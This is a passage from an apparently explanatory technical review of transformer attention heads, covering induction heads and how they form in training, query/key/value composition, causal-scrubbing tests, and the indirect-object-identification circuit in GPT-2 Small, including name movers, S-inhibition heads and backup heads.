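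| Copying: an earlier occurrence of the current token | 1.5% |
| The token before that occurrence | 1.0% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, quotes and brackets | 5.8% |

Induction on the token itself, the pattern behind induction heads, therefore took about 0.7 per cent of all attention, including sinks. The exclusions may also have removed some useful attention to the start of each passage. Oskin notes that the sink and long-distance shares depend on passage length.

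These small numbers are weak evidence about whether heads are routers, because "copying" in the census refers to where a head reads, and the census didn't cover OV circuits. A head whose OV circuit copies could read the previous token or a noun 40 tokens back.

Oskin also found that the median head's most common operation accounted for only 23 per cent of its attention outside sinks. By this measure, 1,005 of the 1,024 heads were "diffuse". However, a head could put all its weight on a single position on each input and still count as diffuse, if that position were the previous token on 23 per cent of inputs and something else on the rest. The result also depends on how narrow the categories are. After Oskin merged them into four families, 191 heads read almost entirely from nearby tokens.

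Averages can also hide a rare but important operation. Suppose a head gives induction targets 95 per cent of its attention on 2 per cent of inputs and none otherwise. Its average share for induction is only 1.9 per cent, even though it is an excellent router on those inputs. Some of Mistral's heads are much more specialised than the average suggests. One head in layer 18 put 51 per cent of its non-sink attention on induction targets. When the previous two tokens matched an earlier passage, the token that followed the match received 176 times as much of that head's attention as tokens at that distance usually did.

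To test whether such heads help predict the next word, Oskin chose 16 that read distant earlier occurrences of the current token. Oskin then added a rule to a simple word-based predictor to copy whatever had followed the token at those positions. This raised the predictor's agreement with Mistral's top guess by about 1.6 percentage points, while copying from the most recent occurrence raised it by 0.6 to 0.7. The heads were selecting useful positions, but Oskin didn't ablate them, so the result doesn't show how much Mistral relies on them.

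### Is the head the right unit?

A head can also look diffuse because it contributes to several operations at once. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer performs more operations than it has heads, so one head takes part in several operations and one operation can be spread over several heads.

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an update from Anthropic's interpretability team, tested this by training a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. The substitute had 100,000 features, each of which moved one kind of information using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers restricted each feature to one head, the substitute needed two to four times as many active features to match the original layer equally well, and the features became harder to interpret. A restricted model should do somewhat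 worse anyway, and the team called this only a "moderate update" towards superposition. Features for induction were more concentrated, relying mainly on heads already known to perform induction.

The update also reports preliminary evidence that where information moves and what moves are linked in trained models, even though different matrices control them. In the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, training directs attention towards values that reduce the loss and adjusts those values to suit the positions that attend to them. Each change reinforces the other, which may explain the link.

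In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided attention layers into thousands of small units, each of which can write in only one direction. About a quarter drew on more than one original head. In Pythia-160M, a unit that predicts a repeated "you" was split almost equally between two heads in the same layer. In Llama-3.1 8B, given "36+62=", three units carried information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and a third to last digits from 6 to 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

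Content can therefore travel in pieces much smaller than a token, but selection seems harder to divide. He and colleagues found that their units performed worse with narrower queries and keys, so they kept both as wide as in the original heads. Each head in an ordinary transformer also has only one attention pattern at each reading position, so smaller units inside it can carry different information but must all take it from the same mix of positions.

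Several heads together can be more selective than any one of them. Suppose one head gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two positions. A second head gives them 0.1 and 0.4, puts the rest on a sink, and writes the same kind of content with the opposite sign. The contributions from the second position cancel, leaving only the first position's content, with a weight of 0.5. Neither head looks like a router on its own, but ablating the second would bring back the content from the second position.

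## Induction heads: copying the token that came next last time

Heads in the same layer can sharpen one another's selection, while a head in an earlier layer can determine where a later head reads. The best-understood example of this interaction across layers is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models without MLP layers. Given a sequence A B … A, an induction head raises the logit of B, the token that followed the earlier A.

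### How two heads find the next token

Suppose a model is given "Mrs Dursley saw Durs" and has to predict the next token. "Dursley" splits into three tokens, " D", "urs" and "ley", so A is "urs" and B is "ley". An induction head has to attend to the position after the earlier "urs", because attending to "urs" itself and copying it would predict a second "urs".

A single attention layer can't do this. A head scores a position using only two residual streams, the one at its own position and the one at the position it might read. In the first layer, the stream at "ley" contains nothing about the token before it, so no first-layer head can pick out "ley" because it followed "urs". The circuit therefore needs two heads in different layers:

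1. A previous-token head at "ley" attends to "urs" and writes that token's identity into the stream at "ley". The position now has a tag meaning "preceded by urs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "urs" turns the current token into a query. Its key matrix reads the tags, so the query matches the one at "ley". The OV circuit then copies "ley".

| Position | Token | Tag from the previous-token head | Score from the second "urs" |
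|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | 0 |
| 2 | D | Mrs | 0 |
| 3 | urs | D | 0 |
| 4 | ley | urs | 10 |
| 5 | saw | ley | 0 |
| 6 | D | saw | 0 |
| 7 | urs | D | 0 |

With these invented scores, "ley" gets 99.97 per cent of the attention. If the current token hasn't appeared before, the induction head attends to the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

The same steps can be written as a formula. If the previous-token head puts all its attention one position back, the stream at position j after the first layer includes two terms:

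x_j = W_E t_j + W_OV^prev W_E t_(j−1)

The part of the induction head's score that depends on the tag is then

(W_E t_i)^T W_Q^T W_K W_OV^prev W_E t_(j−1)

Everything between the two token vectors multiplies out to one matrix, with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. For induction, its diagonal should be large, so that the score peaks when the token before position j is the same as the token at position i. Elhage and colleagues applied their eigenvalue statistic to this matrix and to each head's OV matrix, and the induction heads were all at the extreme positive end on both. They had selected these heads for reading strongly from the previous-token head, but a strong link could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, so the selection didn't guarantee the result.

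In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported much the same structure in other two-layer models. The previous-token head's OV matrix copied the token into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix mapped it back to the usual token embedding.

### Query, key and value composition

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V all take the residual stream as input, so an earlier head's output can affect a later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these three effects Q-, K- and V-composition.

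The circuit above uses K-composition, since the previous-token head changes the induction head's keys. In models that store each token's position in the residual stream, an induction head can also use Q-composition. A head in an earlier layer attends from the second "urs" to the first and copies its position, 3. The induction head then turns this into a query that matches position 4. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of algorithm pointer arithmetic.

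In V-composition, a later head copies information that an earlier head has moved. If two heads in successive layers both attend to the previous token, together they move information from two positions back. With the attention patterns held fixed, the pair acts like an extra head whose pattern is the product of the two patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. They often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, perhaps because virtual heads already supply that information. In larger models, virtual heads might have more abstract functions, such as moving information from the subject of the previous clause.

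V-composition chains two movements of content, and the result is another movement of content. Q- and K-composition change the attention pattern, and so change where the later head reads. They are like computing the address a pointer holds, whereas V-composition is like passing along a stored value. The previous-token head therefore copies "urs" only so that another head can find "ley", which wouldn't be obvious from studying the previous-token head alone.

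Elhage and colleagues measured composition between two heads by multiplying the matrices that connect them and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. In the two-layer model they studied most closely, the only strong link seemed to be K-composition between the induction heads and one previous-token head. They later fixed a bug in their code, and that link remained, but two of the induction heads turned out to read also from another head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-step account simplifies how they match tokens.

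They checked V-composition separately by freezing every attention pattern and removing the paths that ran through two heads in turn, known as virtual heads. The loss changed little, so virtual heads mattered little in that model. Because the patterns were frozen, the experiment couldn't measure Q- or K-composition, which work by changing the patterns.

K-composition also makes it harder to assign credit. The induction head's attention pattern shows a large weight on "ley" but not the head's dependence on the "urs" before it. Gradients may not help either, because they almost vanish when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token. A gradient-based measure would then give the first "urs" little credit, even though the circuit needs it to find "ley".

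### The test on repeated random tokens

On ordinary text, a head can seem to be doing induction when it is attending to any earlier word that could plausibly come next. Random tokens rule this out, because no token is more plausible than another. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a random sequence repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* used this test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token that induction predicts will come next (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). To measure prefix matching, the researchers generated 25 random tokens, repeated them four times and put a start marker in front. The score is the average attention that each token gives to the positions just after its own earlier occurrences. To measure copying,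 they converted the head's output to logits, kept only the increases above the average, and calculated the share of the total increase that went to the token that the head was reading.

The definition covers only behaviour, so a head built by Q-composition would qualify too. In small models without MLP layers, the prefix-matching and copying scores both agreed well with measurements from the weights. Those measurements are much harder to make in larger models, so researchers rely on the scores there. In Anthropic's models with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads were in the first half of the network. Tom Lieberum used the same criterion on the public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found candidate heads mostly in the middle and later layers.

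### How much the textbook account explains

A head can pass the random-token test and still do something more complicated on real text. Scherlis tested this by replacing heads' attention patterns with idealised ones and measuring how much of each head's contribution to the loss survived. When the previous-token head always attended exactly one position back, 99 per cent survived. When the induction head attended only to exact A B … A matches, or to the first token if there was no match, about 65 per cent survived. Including matches on two successive tokens recovered a further 10 per cent.

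Causal scrubbing is a more demanding test because it also checks which inputs each part of a head uses. Researchers specify which inputs to a circuit should matter, then replace all the others with the corresponding inputs from an unrelated text. If they are right, the model should predict as well as before.

One team applied this method to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. Two of the second-layer heads were induction heads. The team measured the loss on web text at tokens after which induction tends to help. The loss was normally 0.160 and rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on unrelated text. These heads therefore lower the loss by 0.053, and the team reported how much of that reduction each hypothesis recovered.

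The textbook account specifies all three inputs to the induction heads. The queries should depend only on the current token's embedding. The keys should depend only on what the previous-token head brings from exactly one position back, and the values only on the embedding of the token being read. The team tested these restrictions separately and then together, and went on to relax them in several ways:

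| What the induction heads could use | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus the full output of the previous-token head and three "same-token" heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
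| As the third row, but treating same-token heads as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| As the fifth row, plus some exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The textbook account recovered only about a third of the heads' contribution. In every row, the last figure is close to the product of the other three (for the textbook account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36). Each restriction seems to remove roughly the same share of the remaining contribution whether or not the others are applied, which makes sense for a head that needs the right query, key and value at the same time.

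Most first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. The induction heads' matrices had apparently adapted to this change, so removing it made the heads perform worse. Restoring the average effect brought the values to 97 per cent, where they stayed. This wasn't enough for the queries and keys, which also used the two tokens before the current one, probably because a match on " D" and "urs" is better evidence of a repeated name than a match on "urs" alone.

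The three "same-token" heads have misleading attention patterns. In the first layer, every copy of a token has the same embedding, so reading earlier copies gives the same result as reading the current one. When one of these heads attended from the word "Democratic" to every earlier "Democratic" in the text, it therefore only looked like long-distance retrieval. When the team treated the heads as if they always read the current token, the queries still recovered 97 per cent.

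Even the previous-token head didn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", the apostrophe takes up two tokens, and the head attended to the "I" before them. It also behaved differently around quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to". Allowing roughly for these exceptions raised the figure for the keys from 91 to 94 per cent.

These heads therefore copied something close to what the textbook account predicts, and most of the complexity was in where they attended. However, restricting the values tests only which information enters the OV circuit. The evidence that the output is a copy comes from the weights and the copying score. Scherlis found that the OV circuit in the Redwood models copied tokens, with some blurring between tokens of similar meaning.

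### Why partial matches help

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied what a head that matches on several tokens should do when only some of them match. They used artificial sequences in which each token depends only on the two before it. Each sequence had its own randomly chosen rule, so a model had to infer the rule from the sequence itself.

An obvious strategy is to find every earlier place where the same two tokens occurred and count what came next. This is what an induction head does if its attention is perfectly hard. But exact matches are rare in short texts, and after a single match the model would be certain that the same token must follow again. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer induction circuit can do something more flexible. First-layer heads copy the last two tokens into each position, and one second-layer head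 compares them with the current pair. If c_j is the number of tokens that match at position j, the predicted probability of token v is

P(v) = Σ_(j: t_j = v) e^(βc_j) / Σ_j e^(βc_j)

where β sets how sharply the head prefers better matches.

Suppose one earlier position matches on both tokens, three match on one, and twenty match on neither. With β = 2, the full match gets 56 per cent of the attention, the three partial matches share 23 per cent, and the rest share 21 per cent. With β = 5, the full match gets 98 per cent. Without the full match, the partial matches would automatically get most of the attention. Statisticians built similar rules by hand for older language models, which counted short word sequences and used even shorter ones when there was too little data on the longer ones.

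A start marker is another way to make the head's predictions less confident. In this construction, the marker's value is an equal mixture of all the tokens, so attending to it has the same effect as adding a few imaginary observations of each token. With five possible tokens and one imaginary observation of each, the token that followed a single real match gets a probability of 2/6 instead of 1. Unlike the attention sinks described earlier, this sink changes the head's prediction.

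Trained models, including ordinary transformers with MLP layers, learned the same solutions. In one set of sequences, pairs that ended in the same token tended to have similar successors, and the models gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to a match on the one before it. A hand-built circuit with two adjustable numbers predicted as well as the fully trained models.

The heads in this construction pass on tokens unchanged, as the routing account requires, but they blend several positions by design. Some of the diffuse attention in real models may be useful averaging of this kind. These experiments used a vocabulary of five tokens, so they don't show how common such averaging is in real models.

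### How induction heads appear in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) followed 34 models through training. It defined in-context learning as getting better at prediction further into a text, and measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. With a gap of 0.4, a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models, which can't form the two-head circuit, showed neither the heads nor the bump.

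The changes in individual predictions also fitted induction. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, one model became much better at finishing "Dursleys". But it became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" the previous two times.

Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so the team changed the architecture to make induction easier. In the modified models, each head could blend the key at a position with the key from the position before:

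new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. The shifted key does the previous-token head's job without a second layer. One-layer models had evidently lacked this shifted key, since they developed in-context learning once it was added. Deeper models developed in-context learning earlier than before.

The team also removed heads one at a time from trained small models, keeping the attention patterns of later heads fixed. In models without MLP layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the measured gap, apparently because the model got worse at ordinary prediction and context could help it more. The team didn't run these ablations on its largest models, and researchers still dispute how much in-context learning in models of that size depends on induction heads.

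*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) replicated the finding of induction heads in Pythia models. Ablating the induction circuit barely changed a separate measure, of how the models handle the forms of written words, so removing these heads does not damage everything the models do.

### Why the change is sudden

Theorists have since tried to explain the abruptness using simpler models. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed only the first half of the circuit. They trained a single attention head to output the previous token at every position, and varied the number of training sequences. With few sequences, the head attended equally to every position. At around 300 sequences, its attention shifted abruptly to the previous token and the loss fell sharply.

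In their theory, uniform attention and previous-token attention are two valleys in a landscape that depends on the data. As the number of sequences grows, the second valley deepens until it becomes the lower one, and attention suddenly switches to the previous token. When they removed the softmax, the head first learned to attend uniformly and then shifted gradually towards the previous token. Softmax therefore seems to cause the jump, and the theory predicts no warning sign before it. However, this jump occurs as the amount of training data increases, whereas the 2022 study observed one during training. The head also learned from labelled answers instead of by predicting text, so the theory may not fully explain what happens in language models.

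Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal studied both halves together in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026). Their models read a list of random vectors, then one more vector correlated with a single earlier one, and had to output the vector that came right after that earlier one. There are no words to memorise, and only the correlation marks the right position. After a plateau, the loss dropped suddenly, just as a previous-token head appeared in an earlier layer and an induction head in a later one. Each head then scored close to 1 on a measure of its attention pattern.

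The team next froze the attention layers of one of these models and retrained only its input and output embeddings, on a task involving handwritten characters. The model reached 90 per cent accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed by a model trained from scratch. Because the circuit had been trained only on random vectors, this is good evidence that the same matching and copying can work on new kinds of content once the embeddings have been adapted. Several architectures without attention did much worse on the original task, even with 30 times as many training steps.

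Gonon and colleagues also studied how such a head learns to select the right position. They fixed a perfect previous-token head and a perfect copying circuit, and trained only the matrix that scores matches. They proved that if training succeeds and certain technical conditions hold, this matrix keeps growing and attention gets ever closer to falling entirely on the right position. In some of their runs, the matrix never fully reached the predicted direction, and they couldn't tell whether it would have with more training.

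In the theorem, the right position's smallest lead over its competitors grows very slowly, like half the natural logarithm of the number of training steps, so raising the lead by 1 takes about seven times as many steps. For the right position to get half the attention among n positions, it needs a lead of about ln n, which takes a number of steps proportional to n². If the same law held for longer texts, reaching that share among a million positions would take about a million times as many steps as among 1,000.

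## Copying the right name: the indirect-object circuit

An induction head finds an earlier match and copies what followed it. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a copying head could copy either name, but only "Mary" makes sense. Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small chooses between them. John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification.

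They built test sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. But the right name received only 49 per cent of the probability. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let the model continue 300 similar prompts and counted only the right name as correct. The model succeeded on 79.7 per cent of them. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", against 19 of the 255 with other objects. The two results don't conflict, because the first test compares only the two names, while the second counts any word other than the right name as a failure. The circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but it doesn't explain why the model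 writes a name at all.

### Seven classes of head

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and writing down the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that together do something similar. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching, taking the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names.

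| Class | Heads | Acts at | Mostly attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | Tags that word as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" | Signals the same thing |
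| S-inhibition | 4 | The final "to" | The second "John" | Turns the name movers away from the first "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | The final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The final "to" | Varies | Supplies the name if the name movers are missing |

The S in S-inhibition stands for subject. Three of the heads, one duplicate-token and two induction, fit their class only loosely. The induction heads also play an unusual role here, because the rest of the circuit uses the position they find rather than the word they would copy. Copying the word after the first "John" would predict "went", which is no use at the end of this sentence.

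### The name movers copy either name

On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues compared each head's attention to a name with how much its output added to that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81 for both the right name and the repeated one. The name movers also had copy scores above 95 per cent, so they copy names in general, not just the ones in a particular sentence.

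A name mover that attended to "John" would therefore copy "John" just as strongly. Its OV circuit doesn't favour the right answer, so which name the model predicts depends on where these heads attend. The negative name movers attend in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the loss when it makes a mistake.

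### How the model redirects them

A name mover's attention to the two names depends on its query at "to" and its keys at the names. Each position in GPT-2 Small can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the residual streams at "Mary" and the first "John" can't contain information about the second "John", which comes later. Information about the repetition can therefore affect the name movers' attention scores only through the query.

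Wang and colleagues patched the routes from earlier heads into the name movers' queries and found four heads with a large effect, the S-inhibition heads. Patching all four routes at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads, on average, put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". They read the information that the duplicate-token and induction heads wrote there (V-composition) and use it to change the name movers' queries (Q-composition).

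Their output could say "avoid the name John" or "avoid that place in the sentence". To separate these token and position signals, Wang and colleagues ran altered sentences, saved the S-inhibition heads' outputs, and patched them into the original run. Swapping "Mary" and the first "John" reverses the position signal. Changing the names alters the token signal. The resulting logit differences were:

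| Name in the token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six results, with an average error of 7 per cent of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. T is 1, 0 and −1 in the top, middle and bottom rows. With both signals reversed, the sum is −3.30, close to the measured −3.16. The model then prefers "John" almost as strongly as it preferred "Mary" before, although the intervention doesn't change the text or the heads that copy the name. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, replicated the roughly linear pattern and tests whether a method can separate the two signals.

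The position signal, which Wang and colleagues describe as a pointer, comes mostly from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from sentences with an altered position signal caused at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Using sentences with a different repeated name at the same position caused less than 8 per cent of that drop. The token signal must come mostly by another route, perhaps from the S-inhibition heads reading the second "John" directly.

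If repetition drives the choice, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence was about John, it did so only 0.4 per cent of the time.

### What the pointer refers to

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to be mainly the distance between the two mentions of "John". Lengthening the start of the sentence had left the logit difference unchanged, so the signal wasn't an absolute position. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a simpler signal using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. In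 layer 5, which contains several of the circuit's induction heads, the three features that mattered most to the logit difference all responded to repeated names that had earlier appeared just before or just after "and".

They then tested the idea without the autoencoder. At the second "John", they replaced the outputs of the two attention layers containing induction heads with outputs from another sentence. That sentence had different names, extra text at the start and more text between the two mentions, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 per cent of its logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When the replacement came from a sentence that differed only in having "alongside" in place of "and", it kept 43 per cent. The pointer seems to identify a name by its position relative to "and" more than by its numbered position in the text.

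Such a description takes up very little space. In *Talking Heads* (2024), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick looked for it in the weights of GPT-2 Small. They used singular value decomposition to split each head's OV matrix into 64 pieces, each of which reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another. They had learned little about which heads communicate by comparing whole heads, but comparing pieces worked much better. In each S-inhibition head, one or two pieces were connected to a name mover far more strongly than the rest.

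Next they overwrote an S-inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of one such piece's output direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether the name mover's attention turned away from the first or the second name in the sentence, regardless of which name was the right answer. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained nothing from the sentence, so it couldn't have carried the identity of the name to avoid. Other pieces and other heads had no comparable effect. The duplicate-token head they studied used two dimensions to send its signal.

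Changing attention does not always change the answer, so Merullo and colleagues also patched only these directions between sentences with opposite correct answers. This removed 97.5 per cent of the logit difference on average and switched the model's answer in 35 per cent of cases. For a direction that earlier researchers had optimised for this purpose, the figures were 111.5 and 45.1 per cent. The channels found in the weights are therefore responsible for much of the choice, although patching them alone usually does not make the model give the other name.

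A signal this small can also be limited in how many objects it can distinguish. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and had it supply the missing one. Varying the signal along one direction could move the name mover's attention to the first or last object but not reliably to those in between. Varying it along three directions together could reach each object, and the settings that selected each one formed a wedge in the three-dimensional space. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and started to break up. When the researchers chose the setting by hand, based on the right object's position in the list, accuracy with three objects rose from 64 to 86 per cent. With eight objects it reached about 51 per cent, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. The name mover could copy many of these objects once its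 attention was directed to them, so much of the model's trouble with long lists was in selecting the right object.

### Do the signals depend on the names?

The token signal depends, by definition, on which names the sentence uses. The stronger position signal depends on how the sentence arranges the names but not on which names they are, at least for names like those in the tests. This is the best evidence in the circuit for the pointer comparison.

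Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that heads in this circuit usually communicate through only a few of the directions in each other's query and key matrices. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined the method to trace a circuit for a single prompt. For each head that attends to some position, the method finds a small set of incoming signals whose removal would bring that attention below a threshold. Most of these signals used a single direction.

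In GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second. The same name mover appeared in both groups but received nearly opposite signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name, "Kelly", comes second. Four heads wrote a feature at "Kelly" that an automated labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head wrote the same feature at the final "to", and the match made the name mover attend to "Kelly". When the right name came first, the circuit relied on vaguer structural cues.

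This fills a gap in the original account by Wang and colleagues, who assumed that the keys at the names held little useful information for the task and concentrated on the queries. Although the keys can't indicate which name the sentence will repeat, they can indicate which came second, which gives a query for "the second one" something to match. The labels are weaker evidence than the interventions, because a language model both wrote and graded them.

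In another model, Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead of the order of the names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same heads, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. Franco and colleagues found that more closely related languages shared more signals, though with four languages they had only six pairs to compare. The same set of heads can thus select a name in many settings without using one general signal for "the other person".

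### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had started to supply the name. They labelled the eight with the largest effects backup name movers, excluding those already in another class. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two favour "John". Kissane and colleagues found that one of the eight also copies digits and helps to complete web addresses, and estimated that about 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 Small do at least two unrelated things.

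In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups compensate when the name movers are removed. On their prompts, removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups therefore contribute somewhat even in the intact model. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response supports the behaviour. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't trigger the same backups.

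McDougall and colleagues found that the negative name movers also help, by suppressing the right name less once the name movers stop promoting it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation on ordinary text when they removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes. Later components made up for part of the loss, though the amount varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss. Some of the repair came from the final layer normalisation, which rescales whatever remains in the stream. The backup name movers mostly don't depend on this rescaling, since they kept about 80 per cent of the growth in their effect when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed.

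Researchers don't yet know why models have backup heads. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as a possible cause, since it disables random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. Because of the backups, the model's ability to copy the name doesn't depend on any particular set of three heads.

### What the 26 heads leave out

The 26 heads retain 87 per cent of the logit difference when every other head is held at its average output. A circuit can pass this test and still lack parts that the model would use in other conditions, such as the backup heads. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. If the circuit contains everything relevant, it should perform similarly to the full model when the same heads are removed from both.

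The circuit and the full model performed alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes with no obvious pattern, so they gave little clue to what the circuit was missing. Gong and colleagues reduced a narrower mismatch, between how the circuit and the full model respond to losing their name movers. They searched for heads whose effect grows after that loss and added the top eight to a circuit without backups, which cut the mismatch from 0.47 to 0.24. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had documented had a mismatch of 0.30.

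The larger omission is the MLP layers, which stayed active in all these tests. Removing any single MLP layer after the first made little difference, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model on average preferred "John". Those layers may process the names or the signals between heads, or they may only keep the residual stream in a form that later heads can read. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities. The 26 heads explain how information moves between positions, but they can't perform the task without the MLP layers' processing at each position.

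The circuit also carries over only partly to GPT-2 Medium, a bigger model. Wang and colleagues again found only a few heads that directly affected the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names.

### Copying comes before suppression

If copying and selection are separate abilities, a model could learn one before the other. Dahiya and Blondin found this in the Pythia models, which temporarily prefer the repeated name early in training. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 0.317 at step 2,000, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the model kept getting better at predicting text in general. Nine more training runs of that size averaged 0.277 at their lowest points. The models preferred the repeated name only relative to the other name, since the smallest model's top prediction at that stage was almost never either one.

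The researchers selected heads that seemed to cause the error. They checked, on new names and templates, that the error shrank when they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name. They then used the value swap described earlier to give these heads a different name to read at the first "John". The table shows how the logits changed at each model's low point. The margin is the right name's logit minus either the repeated name's logit or an unrelated name's logit, whichever is larger.

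| Model | Repeated name | Substituted name | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −2.025 | +2.257 | +0.972 |
| Pythia 160M, separately trained | −0.478 | +0.550 | +0.412 |
| Pythia 410M | −0.732 | +0.754 | +0.596 |
| Pythia 1B | −0.364 | +0.417 | +0.212 |

In all four models the heads were already copying, but nothing made them copy "Mary". When Dahiya and Blondin varied which of the two positions held a name, putting it in both raised its logit by less than the sum of the two separate effects, so the second "John" got no extra boost from matching the first.

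They also asked whether the heads limit the damage through how they divide attention between the two mentions of "John". Some weakening would happen with any division, because a head that splits a fixed amount of attention between two mentions reads less from each. They therefore split each head's total attention to the two mentions evenly, so that weights of 0.30 and 0.10 would both become 0.20, without changing the value vectors. In seven comparisons, covering three model sizes and several stages of training, the heads' own division of attention changed the effect on the margin by less than 0.02 relative to the even split. Some of the error ranges were wider than that, so a small benefit remains possible. Because the total stayed the same, this control does not test the effect of moving attention from "John" to "Mary", which is how GPT-2 Small solves the problem.

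The Pythia models recover because a form of suppression develops later. In the trained 160M model, the head whose removal hurts performance most puts 0.934 of its attention on the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. The same head gave that position less than 0.01 of its attention at the model's low point and 0.849 1,000 steps later. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose from 0.317 to 0.687, and the logit difference moved 35 per cent of the way to its final value, compared with 68 per cent for the 410M model and 41 per cent for the 1B model.

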